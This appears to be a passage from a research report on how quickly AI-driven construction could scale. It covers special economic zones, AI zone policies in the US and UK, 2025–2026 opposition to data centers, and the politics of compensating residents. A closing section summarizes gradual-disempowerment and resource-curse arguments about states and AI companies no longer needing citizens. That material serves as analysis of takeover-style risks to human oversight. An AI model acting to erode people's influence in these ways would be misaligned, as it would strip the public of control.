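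Preparing a zone also takes time. The World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) reviewed 37 zone projects that the Bank had agreed to finance between 1973 and 2015. In the projects after 1995, weak design and management often kept borrowers from finishing the infrastructure within the planned four to six years. Governments also learned they should have paid more attention to how they acquired land.

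### How fast zones have grown

Shenzhen, which China opened to foreign investors in 1980, is the best-known success. According to Chinese statistics, its output grew about 58% a year from 1980 to 1984, doubling every year and a half. That is close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy. Over the four decades to 2019, growth averaged just over 20% a year, a doubling time of almost four years.

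Shenzhen's early growth rate is less of a precedent than it looks. The city started from a very small base and could bring in money and machinery from neighboring Hong Kong and workers from the rest of China. Xiamen and Shantou, two zones that China opened at about the same time, grew by about 13% and 9% a year in the early 1980s, when the national rate was about 10%. Lighter rules alone therefore don't explain Shenzhen's growth.

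Researchers have tended to study successful zones. To get a broader picture, Frick and colleagues compared 346 zones in 22 countries, nearly all of them emerging economies. Few zones publish reliable economic data, so the team used satellite measurements of light at night, which they found to track the number of companies and jobs in a zone fairly well. They compared the growth in each zone's light between 2007 and 2012 with the growth across the whole country.

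Light from the average zone grew by 14.7% over the five years, or less than 3% a year, and light from the median zone grew by only 2.8% over the same period. The average ratio of zone growth to national growth was 0.98, where 1 means the zone kept pace with its country. Only 65 zones grew considerably faster than their country, while about one in four grew much more slowly than the national average. No country's zones beat the national average by more than 6%.

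The sample leaves out zones that never took off, so the full record is probably worse. On the other hand, a factory that switches to more valuable products may not emit more light, and the period includes the 2008 financial crisis. The sample also excludes zones larger than 10 square kilometers, including Shenzhen, and larger zones within the sample grew faster. The results are therefore least reliable for the enormous zones in the scenarios.

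Tax breaks and national one-stop shops made little difference to growth. Zones did better in poorer, low-cost areas not too far from a large city, and in countries that already had industry. The researchers recorded only whether a one-stop shop existed, not how many months it saved, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from faster approval. Many of these zones were also short of investors, whereas in a takeoff investors would be plentiful and permits might be scarce.

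The World Bank found that even successful zones usually grew fastest in their early years and then slowed to about the same rate as their surroundings. An industrial explosion would need fast growth to continue through many doublings.

### American proposals for AI zones

OpenAI (2024) proposed "AI Economic Zones", which state and federal governments would create together to speed up permits for AI infrastructure. States that subsidized a project could claim a share of its computing power. In January 2025 the company added a plan to connect the zones through shared power and communications networks. One analyst dismissed the January document as lobbying, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI advocates for more funding and ‘AI economic zones’ to drive innovation* (2025). The zones were still only a proposal in June, when OpenAI (2025) repeated the idea and listed nuclear reactors, substations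 and transmission lines among the things they should help to build.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a more detailed plan in *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. The zones would host data center clusters of at least five gigawatts each, preferably on federal land or at old coal and nuclear sites. Agencies would use emergency powers to skip the usual environmental review, claim national security exemptions from endangered species law, and use secrecy rules to protect projects from lawsuits. In return, AI companies would have to defend their systems against foreign spies.

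Fist's plan comes closest to the waiver in *AI 2027*, and it partly answers which laws a president could use. Opponents could still ask a court whether a data center built in peacetime justifies emergency powers. The plan also covers equipment, which waivers alone can't supply. Transformers take one to two years to arrive, and the largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Fist would have the government move the zones' orders to the front of the line, which would make other buyers wait longer until manufacturers expanded.

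### Federal land in the United States

In 2025, the US Department of Energy listed 16 federal sites where it might invite companies to build data centers. Local governments have limited control over federal land, so a developer may avoid a zoning vote. But leasing the land triggers federal environmental review, which a private site might not need.

By late 2026, the plans were large but mostly unbuilt. In July, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion complex at Paducah, a former uranium plant in Kentucky. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) gives an expected completion date of 2031. The site is supposed to get its own gas plant and batteries, but state regulators must still approve an agreement on power service. Even with land and federal support, the project would take about five years after the developer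 was chosen, compared with one to three years for an ordinary data center.

The project furthest along may be at Portsmouth, another former uranium plant, in Ohio. OpenAI joined it in August as a long-term user of the data center. *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) describes a six-year construction project. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that a company applied in May for a state permit for the part of the complex that would stand on private land. Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), citing Heatmap News, reports that the administration is hurrying the federal review. Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohio regulators were still considering the first gas plant in mid-November. The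 project also faces doubts beyond permitting. Gearino (2026), in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*, found analysts who saw more pitfalls than promise in it.

Two other sites had made less progress. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the government had only chosen a company to negotiate a lease with (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, it asked for proposals in October 2025, received some by December, and then turned them down for the time being. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reports that the department wanted to focus on finishing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah. Approval capacity is also limited when an agency wants projects to go ahead but can handle only a few leases at once.

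### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain has gone further in setting up zones, announcing five AI Growth Zones since January 2025, each meant to support at least 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) calls grid connections the biggest obstacle. It promises to reserve grid capacity for the zones and to give them capacity that other projects release. Data centers in Scotland and northern England would also get cheaper electricity.

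Most data centers in the zones still go through the ordinary local planning process. Ministers can take over an application from a local authority, and the government is funding a team of experts to advise councils. The government estimates, but has not yet shown, that the whole package could cut the time to get power by up to five years. Much of the gain would come from moving zones ahead of other customers. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that one large project outside the zones may not get enough power until the 2030s.

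Early planning data do not clearly show that the zones have sped up planning activity. Culham, near Oxford, became the first zone in January 2025 and already had a large power supply left over from a closed fusion experiment. Yet South Oxfordshire, the surrounding district, granted only one relevant permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside, which contains part of another zone, granted ten, up from four, but many of those projects were under way before the area became a zone in September, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*.

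The zones have made some progress. The cloud company Nebius agreed to install AI hardware at an existing campus in the South Wales zone, and *New supercomputer for fusion energy at UK's first AI Growth Zone* (Kavanagh, 2026) reports plans for a research supercomputer at Culham. The number of permissions granted in a zone's first year is a poor measure of success, since developers may still be preparing applications. Data Centre Review suggests that some are waiting until they know more about grid connections, government policy and customers.

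According to Workplace Insight's *Britain’s AI ambitions face delays from planning and energy challenges, report warns*, the think tank Centre for British Progress warns that environmental approvals, planning rules and the grid could still derail large projects. Claims about power can also be unreliable. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation accused a large development in rural Scotland of misrepresenting its power plans.

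### Whether zones take decisions away from residents

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants American states to reject special economic zones for data centers. Its *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* argues that zones lack ways for communities to hold companies accountable and that residents rarely get the benefits. The institute bases this complaint mainly on zones that offer tax breaks. A zone that waived permits would also deprive residents of the hearings and votes through which they can now object.

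The concern about benefits applies at Paducah, where the US Department of Energy expects about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). Governments can design zones to share more of the gains. English councils will keep all the growth in business property taxes from their AI Growth Zones for 25 years, which the government estimates at £5 million to £10 million per site each year. The World Bank also found that zones helped the economies of nearby areas, although the effect fell sharply beyond 20 kilometers.

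Brookings replies that zones needn't bypass residents. Under its proposal for Advanced Industrial Zones, a community and its state would first agree on a plan for the site, including which industries to allow and what residents should get in return. A special commission could then issue permits quickly within those limits, as in the Devens zone in Massachusetts. Grouping factories, data centers and power lines would also reduce sprawl and spare other communities.

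That last argument is fair to people elsewhere but does little for those who live beside the zone. More than half of the people within three miles of the Portsmouth site have low incomes, and the first phase alone could release almost 2,400 tons of air pollutants a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch. Asking residents first is a better answer. It saves little time on the first factory, which has to wait for the plan, but later ones could go ahead without a new vote until the site was full.

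### How much delay a zone could remove

Waiving a rule saves time only if that rule is what holds the project up. Suppose a developer applies at the same time for a federal environmental review that takes 2.2 years, a state permit that takes one year and a grid agreement that takes three. A zone that waived the review and the state permit would save no time, because the developer would still wait three years for the grid agreement.

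If the project generates its own power, the review becomes the longest wait. Waiving it would save about 1.2 years and leave the state permit as the longest wait. With an average construction lag of half a year, and the earlier assumption that machines reproduce at a rate of 0.8 a year, the delay equation gives a doubling time of 2.1 years with the review and 1.6 years without it. Waiving the state permit too would reduce the doubling time to 1.2 years. A zone with its own power and full authority over permits could therefore remove nearly all the approval delay for buildings inside it, but none of the British or American zones has both yet.

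The suppliers are harder to include. The table assumes that capital is delayed by half a year inside zones and by four and a half years outside them, that the industry needs both kinds of capital in fixed proportions, and that companies commit the money at the start of the delay.

| Share of capital outside the zones | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 1.6 years |
| 25% | 1.9 years |
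| 50% | 2.2 years |
| All of it | 2.7 years |

Even with only a tenth of its capital outside the zones, the industry loses more than a quarter of the speed that zones could give it. At first it could avoid this loss by buying from existing suppliers, much as Shenzhen drew on Hong Kong and the rest of China. But that works only while the zones are small compared with the economy around them. Once they needed more steel, copper and turbines than existing plants could make, their growth would depend on how fast those suppliers could expand.

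Turbine factories and steelworks could move into zones, but mines have to be where the ore is, and long power lines have to cross the land between their endpoints. In the small sample of American mines with full federal reviews, those reviews alone took about five to seven years on average. Drawing zones around every mine and along every power line would change the law for much of the country, and would probably need much broader democratic consent than setting aside one old uranium plant.

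## Opposition to AI construction so far: projects, polls and votes

In 2025 and 2026, many Americans opposed the building of AI data centers near their homes. Opponents stopped or delayed dozens of projects and made some more expensive, and voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them in November 2026. Total American construction still kept growing, and 2028 is the first year in which opposition could noticeably reduce it.

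### Projects blocked, delayed or withdrawn

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs that tracks local opposition across the United States. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years up to early 2025. The total was made up of $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones.

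The totals then rose sharply. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figure of $156 billion for all of 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

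How much construction these totals represent depends on what "delayed" means. Delays made up 72% of the first report's total, and a project that opens three months late is very different from one that never opens. The free summary for early 2026 neither defines the word nor separates delayed projects from blocked ones, and Data Center Watch charges for the project-level data that would answer this. News outlets have sometimes dropped the distinction, as when Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* describes all the first-quarter projects as "successfully blocked".

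The dollar values also depend heavily on a few giant projects. Project Jupiter, a campus planned in New Mexico, is worth $165 billion, more than all the first-quarter projects combined. One decision could therefore double or halve a quarterly total.

Relae, another tracker, counts only cancellations. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that community opposition stopped 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ended four more through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

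Some of these projects might have failed without any opposition. Glancy and colleagues found that developers abandon about 40% of ordinary commercial projects, by value, during planning. When a developer who is short of electricity or money withdraws after a hostile hearing, the people compiling a tracker can't easily tell which problem was decisive.

In late October, a map in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) showed 720 American data center sites, with 181 under construction and 539 planned. The 45 projects in the second-quarter count equal about 6% of that total, though the two lists may not define a project in the same way.

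### Local moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary halt on approvals, usually to give officials time to write rules. According to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, local governments need a valid public purpose for a moratorium, such as protecting health or easing pressure on infrastructure, and must define its scope without discriminating.

Moratoria were rare until 2026. Davis and Olson report that local governments passed 173 in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025, and that the total had exceeded 300 by October. Other trackers have lower counts. For example, the newsletter Interconnected listed 55 active moratoria in April and 183 a few months later. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

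Local governments also use moratoria against other kinds of construction. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) covers moratoria on solar farms, wind farms and battery storage as well as data centers. In April, its dataset contained 222 measures, including some on cryptocurrency mining. Of these, 148 were in force, 24 were pending, and 50 had expired or been repealed or replaced. Restrictions on solar, wind and batteries also matter for an industrial explosion, because new factories would need the electricity.

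The number of moratoria is a poor measure of how much construction they delay. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on a project-by-project review by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Areas with moratoria contained about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor), but SemiAnalysis expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, or 11% of that capacity.

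An audit by SemiAnalysis found that most moratoria don't cover the developer's site, don't block the permit it needs, or don't overlap with its timeline. For example, a halt on new applications doesn't stop a developer who already has a permit, and a six-month pause may end before a developer needs a permit. The audit left out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator that could affect far more capacity.

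Many moratoria cover places where nobody has proposed a data center. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several, including an 18-month pause on construction in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and a pause through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, because of its limited water supply. These moratoria don't delay any current projects, but they remove sites that developers might want later.

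### State pauses and electricity rules

Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Few of those proposals became law. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, as MultiState reports.

On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that paused certain environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that cloud and AI companies use. *Pausing Progress?*, from the engineering industry group ACEC, calls it the first statewide moratorium. According to Davis and Olson, SemiAnalysis estimates that the pause has delayed nearly one gigawatt of capacity.

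Other states set conditions on construction instead of pausing it. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania law that requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and obtain the local government's consent before they can get state permits. Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey passed laws to protect other customers from higher electricity bills.

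The federal government is also reconsidering who pays for the grid. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission preliminarily found that six regional grid operators' rules for connecting large users were unjust and unreasonable, and it issued orders to those operators. FXStreet (2026) reports that an earlier Department of Energy proposal would charge such users the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

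Rules requiring developers to cover utility costs mainly make projects more expensive, and they may even shorten some delays. *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026) quotes an industry expert who expects projects to benefit if developers have to cover these costs and use less clean water, because residents would then have less to object to. Under Pennsylvania's requirement for local consent, by contrast, a council can refuse a project no matter how much the developer pays.

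### From proposal to outcome: Monterey Park and Texas

Developers had proposed data centers in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people less than ten miles from downtown Los Angeles, and at least one project was nearly ready for construction. Opponents got a measure on the ballot in June 2026 to ban data centers permanently. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reports that the ban would be California's first and that organizers hoped other cities would copy it.

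The ban passed by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026), and ended the project that was almost ready. McGuireWoods puts the vote in favor at 88%. CP&DR, a California planning publication, notes that protests against data centers had rarely succeeded before. The vote stopped the developer outright after most of the planning work was done, and building faster would not have helped.

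Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the state's grid queue on August 3, which paused new connections for about 1,800 data center projects, according to TechSpot's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (2026).

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Walton (2026) reports in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* that this was a fifth of all planned American capacity and that the risk would grow the longer the pause lasted. By late October, the audit was adding months to projects that needed a connection.

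Abbott's order put more than twice as much capacity at risk as SemiAnalysis found in all the areas with local moratoria. A single office that every project in a large state depends on can therefore affect more capacity than hundreds of towns. Three months later, Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on going further, with a moratorium on data center development until lawmakers passed more protections for residents.

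### What polls show

National polls find more opposition than support, but they don't show how fast opinion has changed. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). In a late 2025 Ipsos survey cited by Tom's Hardware, nearly half of Americans opposed one. In 2026, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported 59% opposition to AI data centers in people's own communities.

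These figures could reflect a large shift in opinion or almost none. In the earlier survey, 44% said they would welcome a data center, so up to 56% might have opposed one, close to the later figure. But some of that 56% were probably undecided, and people may answer differently when a question mentions AI. Measuring the trend reliably would require asking the same question in each survey.

In recent Pew Research Center polls, most Americans opposed data centers and were more fearful than hopeful about AI, according to Herrera (2026) in *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem*.

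Opponents mostly give local reasons. Data Center Watch's first report lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, lower property values and lost green space. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, found similar concerns in the November elections about electricity costs, land use and local control, and also about AI's economic impact. The opposition in *AI 2027* focuses much more on job losses and the danger of AI itself. Most of the local complaints would also apply to a robot factory or a steelworks, since both use a lot of power and make noise.

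Opposition crosses party lines. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has criticized uncontrolled data center growth and its effect on electricity rates, although the president, also a Republican, promotes AI construction. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that both parties campaigned on tighter rules in 2026. Towns and counties in conservative states such as Alabama and Arkansas have adopted moratoria.

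### The November 2026 elections

Voters had already begun to decide on data centers earlier in the year. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a requirement for public approval of tax-financing districts above $10 million, which cities can use to support data centers. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls it the first measure of its kind. On November 3, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*:

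| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Failed |
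| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Review requirement for large developments | 1 | Failed |

The last measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only one where voters rejected a limit. Nine of the 40 results against data centers were non-binding, but the 17 bans alone rule out many future projects. Eleven of the bans were in Ohio, one of the main states for data center construction.

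Places with organized opposition are more likely to hold a vote, because opponents usually have to collect signatures to put a ban on the ballot. The results therefore don't show that 98% of American communities would vote the same way. But voters also rejected every measure that would have helped data centers, including five requests to allow them on particular sites.

Some voters also removed officials who had supported a project. Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, an Ohio city of about 20,000, and Herrera reports that residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Even if Meta still builds there, the recall gives officials elsewhere a reason to be more careful about approving such projects.

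The elections for governor could affect much more capacity than the local measures. Democrats won governorships from Republicans in states with 37% of the country's planned data center capacity (Jassem, 2026, *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure*). Nine states, with about 41% of planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who supports a pause (Palihapitiya, 2026, *How Will the Midterms Affect the U.S. Data Center Buildout?*). Palihapitiya notes that the promised restrictions would apply only to new approvals, and most near-term projects are already approved.

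It is harder to tell whether data centers decided any of these races. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which data centers were at least a major consideration for 56% of voters. But people can call an issue important without changing whom they vote for, and Democrats made large gains across the country. In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decided elections. An analysis linked in McLaren's article found mixed effects in rural counties with data centers.

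### How investors and companies reacted

Investors had worried about the elections beforehand. Gulf Times' *Investors see risk from US polls as data centre backlash builds* (2026) warned in October that a strong Democratic result could hamper construction. Technology stocks did fall sharply that week, and the president blamed the Democrats.

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, dispute that the elections explain the fall in AI stocks. They point out that the stocks had been falling before the vote because investors doubted that revenue would justify the spending. On October 14, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Because two causes were acting in the same month, the fall in share prices is poor evidence of the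 elections' effect.

Bond prices give a slightly clearer signal because they separate data centers from the technology companies that use them. According to Palihapitiya, the extra interest that investors demand on data center project bonds over government debt rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points in the three months to December 2. For Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, it rose by 0.15 points. Investors could have been reacting to doubts about AI revenue as well as politics, and part of the rise may have come before the elections.

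An extra 1.18 percentage points of interest on $10 billion of debt costs about $118 million a year. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year costs about $1.75 billion at the rental price in the earlier estimate. A developer would therefore usually lose far more from a long delay than from the higher interest.

Companies mostly expect to adjust. Before the elections, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said the company had spread its risk across developments in the United States and abroad. Baron Fung, an analyst at the Dell'Oro Group, told Herrera that he expects delays and some shifting of projects but continued progress overall. Other analysts expect the new governors to slow development, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026).

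Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost of delays at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which faces local opposition, permitting problems and difficulty getting power. Alternatives help less once a company has committed to a site, because it can't easily move a campus of that size.

### Whether projects move elsewhere

*The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that a data center banned in one place gets built in another, because demand for its computing remains. That is plausible while most places still allow construction. Meta, for example, has expanded its plans in Louisiana to five gigawatts and more than $50 billion. But an expansion in one state doesn't show that a company moved a project there from another, and published counts of cancelled projects don't track where developers build next.

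Communities also react to data center plans in neighboring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a moratorium after developers approached nearby towns. If more places respond this way, developers will have to look farther away each time they need another site.

Singapore is a clearer example of construction moving elsewhere. *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection* (Thakur, 2026) lists it with Dublin and Frankfurt among the established markets that have begun to resist data centers. Singapore paused new ones from 2019 to 2022 to save land and electricity, and many developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. The pause came from Singaporean officials rather than angry residents, but it suggests that a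 refusal in one small country can move construction without reducing the regional total much.

### Whether total building has slowed

Opposition has had no clear effect on worldwide computing capacity so far. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, but it slowed long before the wave of moratoria. However, the estimate runs only to mid-2026, and it counts chips sold, so it would not show whether some were sitting unused until a building was finished.

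Forecasts of American data center construction were also stable in the first half of 2026. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rejects a widespread claim that companies would delay or cancel half of the capacity due that year. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its year-end forecast by about 1% for data centers that technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent.

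Most of the roughly 38 gigawatts of capacity expected to come online in 2027 also looks safe. In the 20 states with the most of that capacity, developers have already started building about three-quarters of it, according to Barkin and colleagues. A governor who takes office in January 2027 and stops new approvals would have little effect on those projects.

The capacity due in 2028 is less certain to be built. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, and developers have not started building most of it. Thirteen states account for 70% of the total, and ten of them elected a governor in November. Barkin and colleagues consider a long freeze on permits in Texas to be the biggest single risk.

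Palihapitiya reports that forecasts of the capacity delayed after the elections range from about 3 to 15 gigawatts. If the whole delay fell in 2028, it would remove 5% to 24% of that year's expected additions. Even with the largest delay, the country would add about 47 gigawatts in 2028. That would be about 24% more than in 2027, compared with about 64% more without the delay.

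## Whether resistance would grow or fade as AI comes to dominate the economy

American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local contest in November 2026, when people still did most of the economy's work. If AI took over that work, opposition might fade, either because people would share in the gains or because governments would no longer need their agreement. It might instead grow as more people lost their jobs and more towns got a factory or data center. Opposition to past industries sometimes grew and sometimes faded, usually depending more on whether the people who could block an industry shared in its gains than on how large the industry became.

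### Paying for consent

A takeoff would create enough wealth to pay objectors generously. A year's delay to a large data center can cost about $1.75 billion, which is enough for a developer to pay everyone in a city of 20,000 people $10,000 a year for more than eight years.

Most people would wait longer for their share. Binder estimates that giving the whole world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After a slower start, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months and grow tenfold in about five and a half years. Meanwhile, investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and physical goods would become more expensive. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during this boom, so early anger might be about prices rather than jobs.

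Developers already pay communities to pacify opposition and reduce the risk of delay, as van Wijk, Fischhendler and colleagues (2021) explain in *Penny wise or pound foolish?* The UK government's *Community benefits and shared ownership for low carbon energy infrastructure* gives the usual justification: towns hosting energy projects bear local burdens while the whole country benefits.

Studies of wind power suggest that such payments help, but only up to a point. *Can't buy me acceptance?* tested how 811 Germans responded to cheaper electricity, payments to the municipality and payments for social purposes from a hypothetical wind project near their homes. All three benefits appealed to supporters and to the large group without strong views, but they didn't win over the small group of opponents. Such support could be enough to win a local vote, but a few determined opponents can still sue.

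*Wind energy acceptability across five major economies* also found that compensation only modestly increased acceptance among people who were initially negative, while some supporters became more skeptical when it was offered. In the United States, right-leaning people responded more favorably to compensation, which could help developers in conservative states. The pattern was reversed in India and South Africa. Lindvall et al. (2025) remain uncertain how much compensation communities need.

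A Swiss survey found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people living near a proposed nuclear waste site whether they would accept it, and 51% said yes. When they were also offered roughly $2,000 to $6,500 per person per year, acceptance fell to 25%. Many people had apparently seen hosting the site as a civic duty, and the payment made it look like a bad bargain. Few people feel a duty to host a data center, so offering money might reduce support less there. None of these studies tested payments as large as the $25,000 yearly dividend in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

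The meaning of a payment also depends on whether people can refuse a project. *Acceptance, acceptability and environmental justice* found that people in Wales mostly saw wind farm payments as compensation for harm, so the payments gave them no particular reason to change their minds. *Understanding community benefit payments from renewable energy development* attributes much of the variation in British payments to the balance of power between developer and community. If that is right, a town that lost its power to refuse could expect smaller payments, however rich the developer became.

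### States that no longer need their citizens

Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which helps keep governments accountable. An automated economy could supply a government with revenue and weapons without its citizens. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

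*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the public could lose its power to resist without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. States now depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and apply the law. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and officials have some discretion in how they apply the law. As AI replaced these people, governments could ignore the public with less risk. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. In a planning dispute, the local council might still hold its hearing, but a national government could overrule the council with little political risk.

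Compensation could speed up this loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lived on state payments instead of wages, the state would gain leverage over them and lose a reason to represent them. A dividend that persuaded people to accept new factories could therefore make it harder for them to withdraw their support later.

Oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Research that Drago and Laine cite suggests that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt. They doubt that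 such fear would protect people in an automated state, whose rulers could use AI to detect threats early and drones to defeat an uprising.

Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Princeton University describes a model in which regions that start with more human and social capital are also more likely to escape the resource curse. But in that model an outside shock can push a healthy, diversified economy into dependence on one resource, and an AI takeoff might be such a shock.

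The oil comparison applies better to the later stages of a takeoff, because governments would still depend heavily on workers' taxes and votes when companies applied to build the first robot factories. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption is part of what is in dispute here. If opponents blocked enough construction early on, more people would keep their jobs and their influence over government. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and a co-author are also more optimistic about democracy, arguing in the interview *Liberalism Forever* that most of the standard arguments for markets and democratic government would still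 hold with advanced AI. But even if those arguments hold, rulers who no longer need voters might not keep democracy.

### Why opposition could grow

Data center construction would become more visible. If the number of existing and planned American sites, now 720, doubled three times, there would be 5,760, an average of nearly two per county. Many people who now read about data centers in the news would live near one.

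The people who lost out would also be well organized. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series for the Foundation for American Innovation, imagines news media and Hollywood fighting AI first. By about 2030 in his scenario, every member of Congress has some interest group whose survival is at stake. Hammond expects this to produce a rush of failed proposals at first and some real reforms only later. Opposition could therefore grow for years without slowing construction much.

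Workers might have the most power to resist before they have the strongest reason to. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Electricians could stop construction by striking during the early boom, when their pay was good, but a strike would achieve little once robots had replaced them. Opposition would probably slow construction most between these two stages, when many people already felt threatened but companies and governments still needed them.

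### Flooding courts and planning offices

AI also makes it easier to object. Hammond predicts that in the early 2030s, some regulators will suffer the equivalent of a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests stops a computer from working. Courts would face so many AI-assisted lawsuits that they would have to choose which types of dispute to hear. He discussed the same threat in a later Forethought interview. In an earlier part of *AI and Leviathan*, he argues that private companies will adopt AI much faster than governments, which would make it harder for officials to keep up.

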